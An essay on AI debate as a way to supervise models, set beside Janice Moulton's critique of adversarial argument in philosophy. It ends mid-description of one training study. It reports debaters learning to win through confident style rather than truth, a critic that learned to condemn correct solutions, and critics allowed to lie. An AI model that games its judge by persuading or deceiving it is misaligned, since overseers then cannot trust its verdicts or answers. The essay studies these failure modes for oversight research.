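# What adversarial training selects for in AI debaters

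## What is an AI debater trained to do?

AI debate trains language models by having two of them argue about a question before a judge, whose verdict sets their reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The judge can be a person, but in most recent experiments it is another language model that either is weaker than the debaters or lacks access to a text they can read. A training run holds thousands of debates and, after each batch, adjusts the debaters so that whatever won becomes more likely.

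In 1983, the philosopher Janice Moulton argued that a discipline that evaluates work by adversarial test comes to misjudge what competent reasoning is. AI debate trains models on the outcome of an adversarial test, so researchers can measure which abilities the test strengthens. Most of their training experiments use mathematics, code or reading comprehension, where known answers make this measurement possible. Applying the results to philosophy, which usually lacks such answers, requires extrapolation.

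### The supervision problem and the bet

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and trains the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Where people cannot perform a task but can recognise success, as with a robot's backflip, their ratings can provide the score. Irving and colleagues were concerned with harder cases, in which an answer contains a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out flaws, but its criticism may contain mistakes the person cannot see, and so may a reply to that criticism. In a debate, the exchange continues until it reaches something the person judging it can check.

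Their example of counting primes shows how little the judge may have to do. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes lie below 2^100, a number with 31 digits. She also states how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob names such a half. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after about a hundred rounds the two disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. If Alice's total was right, Bob has no winning reply.

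The general version comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the judge can only check a proposed answer x to a question q, it can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some answer survives every possible reply. With polynomially many alternating moves, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which most theorists believe to be much larger than NP. The result assumes perfect play, and Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy.

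For ordinary questions and fallible judges, the proposal's central claim is an empirical bet that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, and rewarding it for winning will favour honesty without anyone having to define honesty. In technical terms, the hope is that both debaters try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing its own strategy alone.

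"AI safety via debate" (2018) describes several ways debate training could fail. Judges may cling to their prior beliefs, whatever the opponent tells them. Training could also cycle if both debaters become honest and lose the skill of exposing lies, and one of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Another worry is that rewarding a debater for convincing a judge is a lot like rewarding it for deception. Irving and colleagues reply that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach a system to fool whatever scores it. Debate at least rewards an opponent for exposing the deception.

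"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two players argued for different labels by revealing pixels one at a time to a classifier, which acted as the judge. The classifier was 59.4% accurate on six random pixels and 88.9% accurate on six pixels that the players chose. The players searched for their best moves against this fixed judge and were not themselves trained.

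### One step of training

One example question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3. Fifty are divisible by 2 and 33 by 3, so a careless person might add the two and answer 83. But that counts the 16 numbers divisible by both (6, 12, 18 and so on) twice, so the right answer is 67.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model through debates on competition mathematics. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's judgment supplies the reward. For each question, the model first plays the proposer. It reasons in private, then writes out a solution with a final answer, say 83. The same model, under a different prompt, then plays the critic. It reads the visible solution and writes a short critique, perhaps that the proposer counted 6, 12 and 18 twice.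 A smaller model, the judge, reads the question, the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is correct. The experimenters sample that decision eight times. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. In general, the proposer gets r and the critic gets 1 − r, so each can gain only at the other's expense.

The training algorithm then updates the model's weights. Google DeepMind's algorithm is proprietary, but *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard one. It runs eight debates on the same question, subtracts the average proposer reward from each proposer's reward, and makes above-average outputs more probable and below-average ones less. It does the same for the critic, separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four attempts by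 the proposer at the divisibility question earn 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25. The average is 0.50, so the update makes the first attempt more probable and the last less probable, and the middle two have no effect. If the first attempt gave 83 in a confident layout and the last gave 67 in a muddled one, the model is now slightly more likely to answer 83.

The truth of an answer affects a debater's reward only through the judge's decision. Kenton and colleagues had reference answers but deliberately used them only to measure the effects of debate training, because debate is meant for tasks that have no answer key. The judge is frozen during training, so any weakness it starts with remains throughout, and the debaters have thousands of chances to come across it.

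Training a model against copies of itself, as here, is called self-play. Irving and colleagues took the idea from programs that learned Go and chess this way. It is attractive because the critic improves along with the proposer, so each always faces an opponent about as strong as itself. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used the judge's confidence in a debater's side as the reward, again without an answer key. They trained the model on pairs of speeches for the same side, teaching it to prefer the one that left the judge more confident.

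The 2018 proposal uses debate to train AIs, which need not keep debating each time a user asks a question after training ends. Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026), in a shorter post about the DeepMind experiment, explain that at deployment they would use only the proposer's first answer. They liken the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts, and they accept that it may lie as long as the proposer's answers are correct.

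### Who chooses the side

In the debate game proposed in 2018, each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one. Irving and colleagues saw it as an advantage that neither debater has to lie. Many later experiments lack this feature and can require a debater to lie.

In an assigned-side debate, the experimenters give each debater an answer to defend, such as 67 for one and 83 for the other. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and Arnesen and colleagues used this format for questions about short stories that the judge could not read. It guarantees a disagreement and starts the judge with a 50% chance of picking the right answer. A model that trains by self-play in this format spends half its practice defending wrong answers.

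A proposer-critic debate starts from an answer that one model, the proposer, has produced itself. The critic can win against the wrong answer, 83, by finding the double count, but its best move against the right answer, 67, depends on the rules. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree or disagree, which makes it closer to a checker than an advocate. Under the 1 − r rule, the critic earns more whenever the judge rejects the proposal, even if the proposal is right. Wells and colleagues chose a proposer-critic format because two debaters free to pick their answers tended to arrive at the same solution, and then either agreed or argued about trivia.

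In consultancy, one model argues for 83, or for 67, with no opponent, and the judge has to notice the double count alone. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) devised consultancy as a comparison for debate and assigned the consultant the right answer half of the time. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people rate a model's outputs. If the raters cannot tell true from false, training teaches the model to sound truthful.

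That design makes consultancy easy to beat, because the consultant argues for a wrong answer in half the trials. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made this point about their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where debate beat assigned consultancy on every task but often did little better than a judge answering unaided. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer, and Elasky and colleagues used this version as their main baseline. The significance of debate beating consultancy therefore depends on which version the experimenters ran.

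### Other sources of reward

Debate training with a model judge is a kind of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with an opponent added. In plain RLAIF, one model scores another's output directly. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. Plain RLAIF is the natural control for a debate experiment because it shows what a model would have learned from the same judge without an opponent.

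Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with an automatic check against the true answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for this kind of training, which it used on tasks such as mathematics problems. A confident tone cannot affect the check, so debate researchers treat RLVR as a rough upper limit on how much the model could have improved if the reward had tracked the truth.

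In best-of-N selection, the experimenter samples N outputs from a model and keeps the one that the judge, or a model standing in for the judge, scores highest. The model is not trained. Khan and colleagues used this method to produce more persuasive debaters. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) used it as a low-compute preview of training, since a protocol that fails the preview is probably not worth a full run. Best-of-N can only select behavior the model already produces occasionally, whereas training can build up, through small changes, habits that the original model almost never showed. It also treats each question separately, so it cannot reveal a trick that a model learns on one question and applies to all the others.

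### Three measures that can come apart

Training directly optimizes a debater's win rate, which is how often the judge sides with the debater, whether or not the debater is right. It affects two other measures only indirectly. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the known truth, and proposal accuracy is how often the answer a proposer offers is correct, whatever the judge decides.

Suppose a proposer answers 100 questions before training, and then again after two different training runs. The numbers are invented.

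| | Correct proposals | Correct proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Proposer's win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 50 | 10 | 60% | 80% |
| After run A | 55 | 52 | 33 | 85% | 64% |
| After run B | 75 | 30 | 0 | 30% | 55% |

In run A, the proposer has learned to make its answers more persuasive. It wins far more often, but its answers are slightly worse and the judge is wrong more than a third of the time. In run B, the critic has learned to attack so forcefully that the judge rejects most of the correct work along with all of the wrong work. The judge's verdicts are now barely more accurate than coin flips, yet the proposer solves more problems than it did before. Wells and colleagues also saw proposal accuracy rise and judge accuracy fall in the same training run. Whether such a run counts as a success depends on whether the goal is to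 get correct answers or accurate verdicts.

Proposal accuracy doesn't apply to assigned-side debates, because the debaters are given their answers. A model's win rate against its own copy is always 50%, so researchers measure its skill against other models. They also have the debaters swap sides, because some answers are easier to defend. Khan and colleagues convert the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Judge accuracy is how often the debater with the right answer beats a copy of itself with the wrong one. Training can therefore make a model much more persuasive without changing judge accuracy, which rises only if the added skill helps the true side more than the false one, as researchers hypothesized in 2018.

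Plain accuracy can also overstate a judge's skill. If a proposer is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts everything scores 90%. The 2026 DeepMind experiment therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares verdicts with the truth across both correct and incorrect answers, so that such a judge gets no credit. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, which averages the judge's separate scores on correct and incorrect proposals.

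### What training selects for

Training selects for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward and so becomes more common. The behaviour may differ from what the designers wanted or from the instructions in the prompt, and the model need not have a goal.

In two experiments, the prompt influenced how the model behaved at the start of training, but the reward had more influence on how it behaved later. Kenton and colleagues, in the 2026 experiment, prompted the model to misbehave, but training still raised accuracy. Wells and colleagues included a note about seeking the truth in their debaters' prompts, but their critic still learned to condemn correct solutions because doing so won debates.

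Training can also only reinforce arguments that the model produces. If the model never writes a decisive refutation, training will instead reinforce an easier way to win the same verdict. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), therefore lists guarantees about exploration among the things that debate needs besides the game itself. It also lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments, in which a false conclusion rests on an error that neither debater can feasibly locate.

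## What did Janice Moulton object to in adversarial philosophy?

Philosophers began to argue about the effects of adversarial testing decades before anyone trained a model on debates, and much of that argument goes back to Moulton's *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (1983, reprinted in 2003). She described a discipline, mainly the English-speaking academic philosophy of her time, in which anyone who makes a general claim expects colleagues to look for counterexamples, and work is considered good if it withstands them. She drew on well-known arguments and common writing habits, and did not survey the field or count anything.

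### Aggression and competence

Moulton thinks people are wrong to link aggression with energy, authority and competence. Aggression ordinarily means hostile and unprovoked attack, which most people dislike, but because of this link the word is praise when applied to men or to occupations such as sales, law, politics and philosophy. She points out that people can work hard without hostility, and that a person bent on beating one rival may lose to another. Even hesitant, heavily qualified speech can be quite powerful, since it gives the impression of careful thought.

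The mistake does harm whether or not aggression has any bearing on ability. If enough people treat aggression as a sign of competence, anyone who wants to look competent has to learn to behave aggressively. This is easier for men, because observers assume they are naturally aggressive even when they show no aggression, and excuse it when they do. A woman has to display aggression before anyone credits her with it, and people then notice and dislike it more. People may also think a woman aggressive just because she is good at her job. Scott Aikin and Lucy Alsip Vollbrecht, in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020), describe a double bind in which a woman goes unheard if she stays polite and meets with contempt if she argues aggressively. Moulton wanted people to stop treating aggression as evidence of ability, whereas some feminists had advised women to become more aggressive for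 the sake of their careers.

It is uncertain how much of the shortage of women in philosophy this explains. According to Rooney (2010), in *Philosophy, Adversarial Argumentation, and Embattled Reason*, women then made up about 20% of academic philosophers in the United States and Britain, compared with close to 40% of academic staff in most other humanities and social sciences, and women in the field often mentioned its combative discussions as one reason. But women also made up nearly half of law school admissions in many places, and law is adversarial by design. Literary studies has been adversarial too. Rooney cites Olivia Frey, who studied the articles published in the literary studies journal *PMLA* between 1977 and 1985 and concluded that all but two used some version of the adversarial method. Rooney infers that philosophy is adversarial in a way other fields are not, but it is also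 possible that something else keeps women away. As Rooney notes, most of Moulton's case about reasoning would stand even if men and women were equally comfortable with combat.

### The case for the method

The word "paradigm" comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used it for the set of theories, questions and standards of evaluation that a scientific community shares. Before Kuhn, the philosopher Karl Popper had described scientific reasoning as deduction. On his account, researchers test a theory that all As are Bs by looking for an A that is not a B, and if they find one, the theory is false. Kuhn replied that scientists do much more than look for counterexamples. They may adopt a new theory because it answers questions they consider important, even if it fails to answer some that the old theory could. Moulton observes that most philosophers had come to accept something like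 Kuhn's account of science but still treated philosophy much as Popper had treated science.

Moulton calls testing a philosophical claim against the strongest opposition the Adversary Method. The Adversary Paradigm is the belief that this is the only way, or at least the best way, to evaluate philosophy. She makes a good case on behalf of the method's defenders. They say that strong opposition brings out the best of both sides, and that a claim that survives it is more likely to be correct than one that does not. They think a gentler test would favour the claim and so be less objective. They admit that some bad claims survive and some good ones fall, because neither side thinks of every argument. But since nobody can tell good philosophy from bad with certainty, they conclude that the harshest test is the best one available. AI debate relies on a similar assumption, that refuting a lie is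 easier than telling one.

Moulton does not ask philosophers to give up the adversarial method. She writes that if it were one procedure among many, there might be nothing to object to, except that hostile conditions are unlikely to bring out people's best reasoning. Hicks (2013), in *The Adversarial Method*, found the same concession on the first page of an earlier version of the paper, "Duelism in Philosophy" (1980), and concluded that she objected to using the method exclusively or almost exclusively. This makes her thesis harder to refute than it first appears, because showing that opposition is useful, or even indispensable, does not contradict it. A defender of the method has to show that philosophers lose little by relying on opposition alone, or that they don't rely on it alone.

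There is a little evidence on the second point. Catherine Hundleby examined how 30 critical thinking textbooks present fallacies, the named types of bad argument, in a study described in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Feminist Perspectives on Argumentation*. In 24 of them she found the norms of the Adversary Method, which favor narrow exchanges that end in decisive refutation. The other six, by specialists in argumentation, did not show the same signs. The study is good evidence of what philosophers teach beginners, but weaker evidence of how they judge one another's research, which was Moulton's main concern.

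### What an opponent's test leaves out

People can debate only if they share some premises and agree to some extent about what counts as relevant data and a good argument. Moulton infers that the method works best on an isolated disagreement about a particular claim. But philosophical claims usually belong to systems of ideas. A critic who rejects a whole system has to attack it one part at a time, each time granting most of it for the sake of argument. Moulton thinks that this can distort the opponent's position and that it makes thought develop slowly.

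Adversarial criticism may also fail to change anyone's mind. Someone who believes in God for several reasons keeps believing after one proof turns out to be invalid, either by repairing the proof or by relying more on the other reasons. People seldom abandon a system of ideas until they have another to replace it. Moulton therefore suggests that a critic may do better to skip the easy counterexamples and show how other premises and data support an alternative.

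The method is also lenient towards vague theories, although severity is supposed to be its chief merit. Moulton calls a claim "programmatic" if its author offers a few examples that fit and predicts that the theory will, after some modification, cover all the rest. Counterexamples don't damage such a claim, because the author can set them aside as details to deal with later, whereas a precise claim gives critics something definite to refute. Moulton thought that epistemology and the philosophy of language were full of programmatic claims, and she describes a familiar type of paper that attacks other people's views for most of its length and ends with the author's own unsupported conjecture. Such theories may disappear for reasons that have little to do with refutation. Her example is the sense-data theories of perception, which she thought lost their following because nobody ever worked out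 the details. A stricter critic could object that an unfinished theory has too little support to be believed, but a counterexample can't show that.

Moulton also objects to philosophers' choice of opponents. If the best test of a view is the most extreme opposition, philosophers will spend much of their time on people who deny the most. They address moral theories to egoists and theories of knowledge to sceptics. They produce many arguments that free will exists and hardly any account of what it would be like, and they debate whether God exists but leave God's nature to divinity schools. Moulton remarks that the philosophers' egoist is not much like a selfish person, since most people who put themselves first still care who comes second, while the egoist is indifferent to everybody else. *The adversary paradigm*, a blog post about controversial speakers at American universities, adds that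 if every view needs an opponent, someone has to keep supplying opponents, however discredited their views. Its example is whether a course on the Holocaust should make room for deniers, and it suggests that answering them would obscure the questions that scholars of the Holocaust really dispute.

Much of Moulton's case depends on denying that an argument good enough for a sceptic is good enough for anybody, a claim that could be used to defend all this attention to extremes. People also reason to figure something out for themselves, to discuss a matter with others who think as they do, or to win over the undecided. The considerations that lead someone to a conclusion may be quite different from those that would defend it against attack, and not just a shorter or looser version of the same argument. In ethics, for example, she thinks the demand for deductive defences has led philosophers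 to assume that there must be one supreme moral principle, because two principles could yield contradictory verdicts and a deduction cannot settle which should prevail. Philosophers then don't consider the possibility that some moral dilemmas have no guaranteed solution.

### The violinist

Moulton's main illustration is an argument she admires, Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion" (1971). Thomson's opponents held that abortion is wrong because a fetus is a person. Thomson grants that a fetus is a person and constructs a case in which another person depends on your body. You wake up connected to a violinist with a kidney disease. A society of music lovers has plugged the two of you together because only you have the right blood type. They tell you that he needs you for only nine months and will die if you unplug yourself. Thomson expects you to agree that you have the right to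 unplug yourself.

The violinist is undoubtedly a person, and he will die if you leave. If you may still leave, those two facts are not enough to make leaving wrong, and they are not enough in the case of pregnancy either. Thomson adds a comparison with property. Your right to what you own does not end because another person needs it, even to stay alive, and opponents of abortion are unlikely to deny this. She also argues that if the violinist needed only nine minutes, you might be an awful person to refuse him, but you would still have the right. In Moulton's retelling, the example shows that a right to life does not follow from being a person. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry gives a more exact account, in which Thomson grants that the fetus has a right to life as well as being a person, but argues that this right does not override a woman's right over her own body.

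Moulton thinks the argument is as effective against its opponents as any argument could be. She says it establishes that abortion would not be wrong just because the fetus was a person, but not whether abortion is wrong or permissible. A woman deciding about a pregnancy may have much else to consider. The pregnancy results from sex, which may bring in guilt or loyalty. Its effects fall only on women. The embryo may be genetically like people she loves, and the baby may be born into a situation nobody can manage, or bring hardship to others. Moulton complains that philosophers have largely ignored this kind of moral reasoning because it is too complex and interrelated to evaluate with counterexamples.

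Moulton explains this by how counterexamples work. To build one, Thomson had to take the feature her opponents relied on and put it in a case that was otherwise different, and clear enough for people to judge without the feelings that surround abortion. The example is persuasive because it leaves things out. But if all the features of a problem matter and interact, an analogy that omits some of them could lead to the wrong decision, while one that includes them all might be just another example of the same problem, and no easier to judge.

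This is less damaging to adversarial argument than Moulton suggests. An opponent can reply to Thomson that you did nothing to bring about the violinist's dependence on you, whereas most pregnancies follow from voluntary sex. The reply is an adversarial move, and it restores one of the features on Moulton's list. A long enough dispute might restore many of them, but only one at a time, each as a point for or against the analogy, and neither side would have the job of weighing them together, as the woman making the decision must. The example best supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that a counterexample can show that an argument fails but gives no positive reason to accept any conclusion. People go wrong when they mistake the defeat of an argument for a decision about the question. Moulton thinks Thomson comes close to this mistake, because Thomson claims to reach some conclusion about the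 morality of abortion while barely discussing the consequences that matter most to the people deciding.

### Socrates and the alternatives

Moulton argues that philosophers misread Socrates when they treat him as a precedent for adversarial philosophy. In Plato's dialogues, he questions people until they contradict themselves. The Greek word for this practice, elenchus, is usually translated as "refutation", which she thinks is misleading because the elenchus succeeds only if the other person becomes convinced. Socrates therefore has to look for premises that the other person accepts and show that they conflict with that person's original belief. His purpose is to shake people's confidence in their cherished opinions so that they can start to inquire with a more open mind. A philosopher using the Adversary Method, by contrast, wants to show that the other party is wrong, on any possible point,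 whether or not the other party agrees.

People who lose a public debate can blame their performance rather than their thesis, and may become more attached to their position because they feel the opposition treated it unfairly. Moulton concludes that the Adversary Method is a poor way to convince anyone who disagrees, though it may still convince onlookers. AI debate is similar in this respect, since it rewards a debater for persuading the judge rather than its opponent.

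Moulton's reading of Plato is open to dispute. Many interpreters have taken Socrates to be insincere and sarcastic, and she acknowledges that somebody could use the elenchus merely to score points. In support of her reading, she cites passages in which Socrates contrasts his own conversation with that of quarrelsome debaters, and others in which his jokes draw a reluctant partner back into the discussion. He also avoids stating an opposing opinion, in case the other person accepts it too easily. Even if she is wrong about Socrates, changing a person's mind by reasoning from premises they hold is a different task from beating them in front of an audience.

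Moulton proposes two other ways to evaluate philosophy. One is to ask how an argument relates to a larger system of ideas. Besides checking whether the argument is valid, a reader would ask which plausible premises would make it a good one, why it matters, and how its conclusion fits with other beliefs. A reader of Descartes, for example, could ask why he needed his proofs of God's existence and how his concept of God relates to his concepts of causation and matter. Historians of philosophy and of science already work this way. This approach addresses her complaint about isolated claims. It is less clear how it would identify bad work, since a false system can be coherent.

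Her other, more radical proposal is that experience may be a necessary part of some reasoning, so two people with different lives could reach different philosophical positions that no argument would reconcile. For example, belief in God might help people who have little control over their circumstances to understand the world and keep going, but do nothing for people who feel able to cope. Moulton says the belief would then be rational for the first group. She offers this only as an illustration, and it is not a strong one, because it explains why a belief might benefit someone but leaves open whether the belief is true, which is what the arguments about God were about.

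### Is opposition optional?

Rooney accepts many of Moulton's criticisms but thinks she conflates hostility between people with reasoning built around opposing positions. Opponents can be respectful. The Canadian philosopher Trudy Govier had made a similar distinction in a 1999 book. She called rudeness, name-calling and intolerance "ancillary" adversariality and wanted to be rid of them. That left a "minimal" adversariality, which seemed to be part of arguing itself. On her account, if I hold a claim X, I think X is correct and its denial incorrect. I therefore think people who deny X are mistaken. If I have to argue for X, I argue against its denial, and those who deny X are, on this question, my opponents. Govier put question marks beside the last two steps.

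Rooney rejects them and the step before them. She argues that thinking a belief is mistaken doesn't involve thinking anything about the person who holds it. She would also rather speak of arguing *with* people than against them, because a good arguer takes account of the other person's evidence and may learn from it. She thinks the language of winning and losing gets the result backwards. If you persuade me that X is false, people will say that I lost, but I have exchanged a probably false belief for a probably true one, and you believe only what you believed before. Rooney traces the appeal of military language to a long tradition in which philosophers pictured reason as a man at war with emotion, the body and other things they considered feminine. John Locke, for instance, warned his readers against the deceptions of eloquence by comparing it to "the fair sex". This history adds to Moulton's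 account an explanation of why philosophers find combat so natural, but it does not by itself show that combat leads them to worse conclusions.

In *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality* (2021), Govier admitted that her six steps were flawed. She kept the idea behind them, that anyone who supports a claim is committed to denying the claims incompatible with it. This opposition is a matter of logic and requires no ill will. Rooney had warned that people slide easily from minimal adversariality into hostility. Govier agreed, but replied that this does not make the two the same.

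Aikin (2016), in *A (Modest) Defense of Fallacy Theory*, concedes that Rooney and Hundleby were right about Govier's version and offers another. He argues that people defend a claim only when someone doubts it or reasonably could, so every argument tries to answer a reasonable challenge, even if the challenger is imaginary. Someone who doubts that all swans are white may have a *rebutting* reason, which shows that the claim is false (a black swan), or an *undercutting* reason, which shows that the evidence is inadequate (you have looked only at swans in Europe). You can answer by vindicating the claim in full or by revising it to something more defensible, perhaps that European swans are white. The *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* summarizes his view as the idea that people argue for cooperative ends and use logical opposition as the means.

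This deals well with the complaint about hostility, since only reasons have to oppose one another. It helps with the attention to extreme positions, because Aikin asks arguers to answer *reasonable* challenges, and it gives construction a small place, because arguers can revise the claim. It does less for Moulton's other complaints. Arguers still take up a single claim and the objections to it, and the conclusion that all arguing answers challenges conflicts with her view that people also reason to work things out for themselves or with others who agree. Hundleby (2013), in *Aggression, Politeness and Abstract Adversaries*, had already objected to Govier that people can exchange reasons without opposing one another's ideas at all. Bailin, in *Argumentation as Inquiry*, describes how people put forward claims, test them, reformulate them and combine the strongest elements of several arguments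 into one coherent view. This process requires both testing and combining, and a model made up only of challenges and replies explains little about how people combine arguments.

Aikin concedes more than he needs to about the teaching of fallacies. He writes that teaching them alone "yields sharks, not arguers". His students ask whether there are any good arguments, and they come back from Thanksgiving having done nothing but accuse their uncles of *ad hominem*, the fallacy of attacking the person. He proposes teaching students to repair arguments as well as find faults in them. This is close to what Moulton wanted, since it keeps the adversarial method but stops treating it as the only one.

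### In defence of the hard question

Other defenders start from the question period after a philosophy talk, when the audience looks for flaws in the speaker's argument. *Adversarialism in Philosophy*, a blog post by a philosopher married to an academic surgeon, compares the two professions. The blogger reports that surgeons often shout and swear at one another, yet ask gentle questions after a research talk and express their contempt later, in the corridor. They explain that referees will catch the mistakes anyway. Their questions become much harder when they review the treatment of patients in their own hospital, where nobody else checks the work. Philosophers, like everyone else, tend to look for evidence that supports what they already think, and they have no controlled trials or replications to restrain them. On this account, hostile colleagues provide that restraint instead.

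The blogger once heard a colleague argue that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms is fundamentally a consequentialist document, one that justifies rights by their results. The blogger asked what its drafters would have had to write to make that reading impossible. The colleague was stumped, and said afterwards that he had never thought about it. An opponent can thus supply a test that a theory's proponent has missed. Stevens and Cohen (2021), in *Angelic devil's advocates and the forms of adversariality*, describe a gentler kind of opponent, a cooperative arguer who takes the opposing role for the sake of the argument. As Govier reports, they think people need such an opponent because without one they deceive themselves about how good their own case is. They also think that nobody can fill the role perfectly, since human arguers are biased and adversarial in attitude.

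In IAI's *Should We Do Philosophy In Dialogue or Debate?*, another philosopher adds that prestigious speakers find it easier to bluff when audiences hesitate to ask sharp questions. The example is a Nietzsche scholar who told a student society that taking Nietzsche's philosophy seriously makes a person's life radically unconventional. An undergraduate asked why, in that case, he was a professor giving a conventional lecture. The scholar said he did not see the question's relevance, though everyone else in the room did. Twenty years later he held the same post and was still publishing on the same themes. The audience may well have learned something from the exchange, but the speaker apparently did not, as Moulton would have predicted of a public defeat.

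These are the best replies to any suggestion that philosophers should be kinder to one another's arguments, and the example of the surgeons is a good reason to separate tough questions from bad manners. They do not answer Moulton's point that an unfinished theory escapes refutation, or her point about the uses of reasoning outside a dispute. The blogger agrees with her about construction, saying that economists sometimes suggest a better way to build a model, but philosophers "never have any positive suggestions" and any help they seem to offer is sure to be an attack. The IAI essay also grants that self-confidence has little to do with insight and that bluster can silence careful reasoning. It adds that no umpire decides who has won, so people may judge the outcome by the theories they already hold.

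Neither side in this literature has much more than examples to go on. Experiments on AI debaters can supply measurements, but only for some of Moulton's charges. They say nothing about how colleagues treat women or whether philosophers misread Plato, and because the experimenters choose the questions, they cannot show which questions a discipline would neglect. Most of them also use mathematics, code or reading comprehension, so any lesson for philosophy is an extrapolation. Four of her claims have a recognisable counterpart among debaters:

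1. Forceful attack passes for competence. A judge would then tend to side with the more confident or combative debater, whether or not that debater was right.
2. Isolated points displace whole positions. The verdict would depend on the one step that a debater chose to attack, and the judge could get that step right and still misjudge the answer as a whole.
3. Fault-finding displaces construction. Training would produce critics skilled at bringing answers down, correct answers included, and do little to help proposers find better ones.
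4. Success against an opponent is a poor guide to sound reasoning elsewhere. A debater that had learned to win would reason no better than before, and perhaps worse, when it had to answer a question with no opponent to beat.

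## Do debaters that win more lead judges to more accurate verdicts?

Moulton thought that philosophers mistake forceful attack for competence. If judges of AI debates make the same mistake, training debaters to win will not make verdicts more accurate and may well make them less so. Irving and colleagues expected accuracy to rise, because they thought the truthful side has the easier job. A debater's skill probably includes some abilities that mainly help the truthful side and others that help either side. A small model makes it easier to see how each kind would affect the verdict.

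### Evidence and style

The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It describes an assigned-side debate between a right answer and a wrong one. "Evidence" means whatever in the speeches bears on which answer is right. "Style" means everything else that moves the judge, such as a confident tone or sheer length. If p is the probability that the judge picks the right answer, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = E + S

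where E is the true side's advantage in evidence and S is its advantage in style. The left-hand side is the judge's log-odds for the true side. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose the true side has an evidence advantage of 1 and the styles are equal. The judge is then right 73% of the time. If the false side gains a style advantage of 1.5, the true side's total advantage drops to −0.5 and the judge is right only 38% of the time. If the true side then learns the same style, the false side's style advantage disappears and accuracy returns to 73%.

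In self-play, both debaters are the same model, so the true side gets any new style that the false side gets. Training that taught only style would therefore produce a debater that beats all its earlier versions but leaves judges exactly as accurate as before. Accuracy improves only if E grows. For example, increasing E from 1 to 1.5 would raise accuracy to 82%.

A consultant has no opponent whose style could offset its own. Suppose the evidence favours its answer by 1 when the answer is right and counts against it by 1 when the answer is wrong. If the consultant has no style, it wins half the time and the judge is right 73% of the time. If it has 1.5 units of style, the judge accepts 92% of its right answers but also 62% of its wrong ones, so its win rate rises to 77% and judge accuracy falls to 65%.

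The model assumes that the effects of evidence and style add together, that a given style helps both sides equally, and that exactly one answer is right. The cancellation can fail if any of these assumptions is false. For instance, confidently inventing facts is more useful to the side that has few real ones. Long speeches may make the judge give less weight to the evidence without favoring either side. If they halve that weight, accuracy drops to 62%. In a proposer-critic debate, the two roles call for different speeches, so the critic may learn a trick that the proposer cannot copy. And if both answers are wrong, the judge has no correct answer to pick.

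### Training on hidden stories

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to find that training debaters to win made judges more accurate. They took questions from the harder part of QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice reading questions about short stories. The wrong answer in each debate was the one annotators had marked as most tempting, and the judge saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after seeing both openings.

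The debaters were copies of Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, which the researchers first fine-tuned on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger model from OpenAI. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right in only half the trials, so it must have accepted at least 44% of the wrong answers. Its stated confidence was also too high. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on human judges' verdicts from earlier experiments, which made it more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence more closely matched how often it was right.

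During practice debates, the model wrote two alternative speeches at each of its turns, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward, r, was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debates that followed from it. The researchers then trained the model with a variant of direct preference optimization, a method that makes a preferred output more probable relative to a rejected one. The standard version uses only the information that one output is better. Theirs also used the size of the difference, by setting a target probability for preferring the first speech:

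P(first preferred) = σ(7r₁ − 7r₂)

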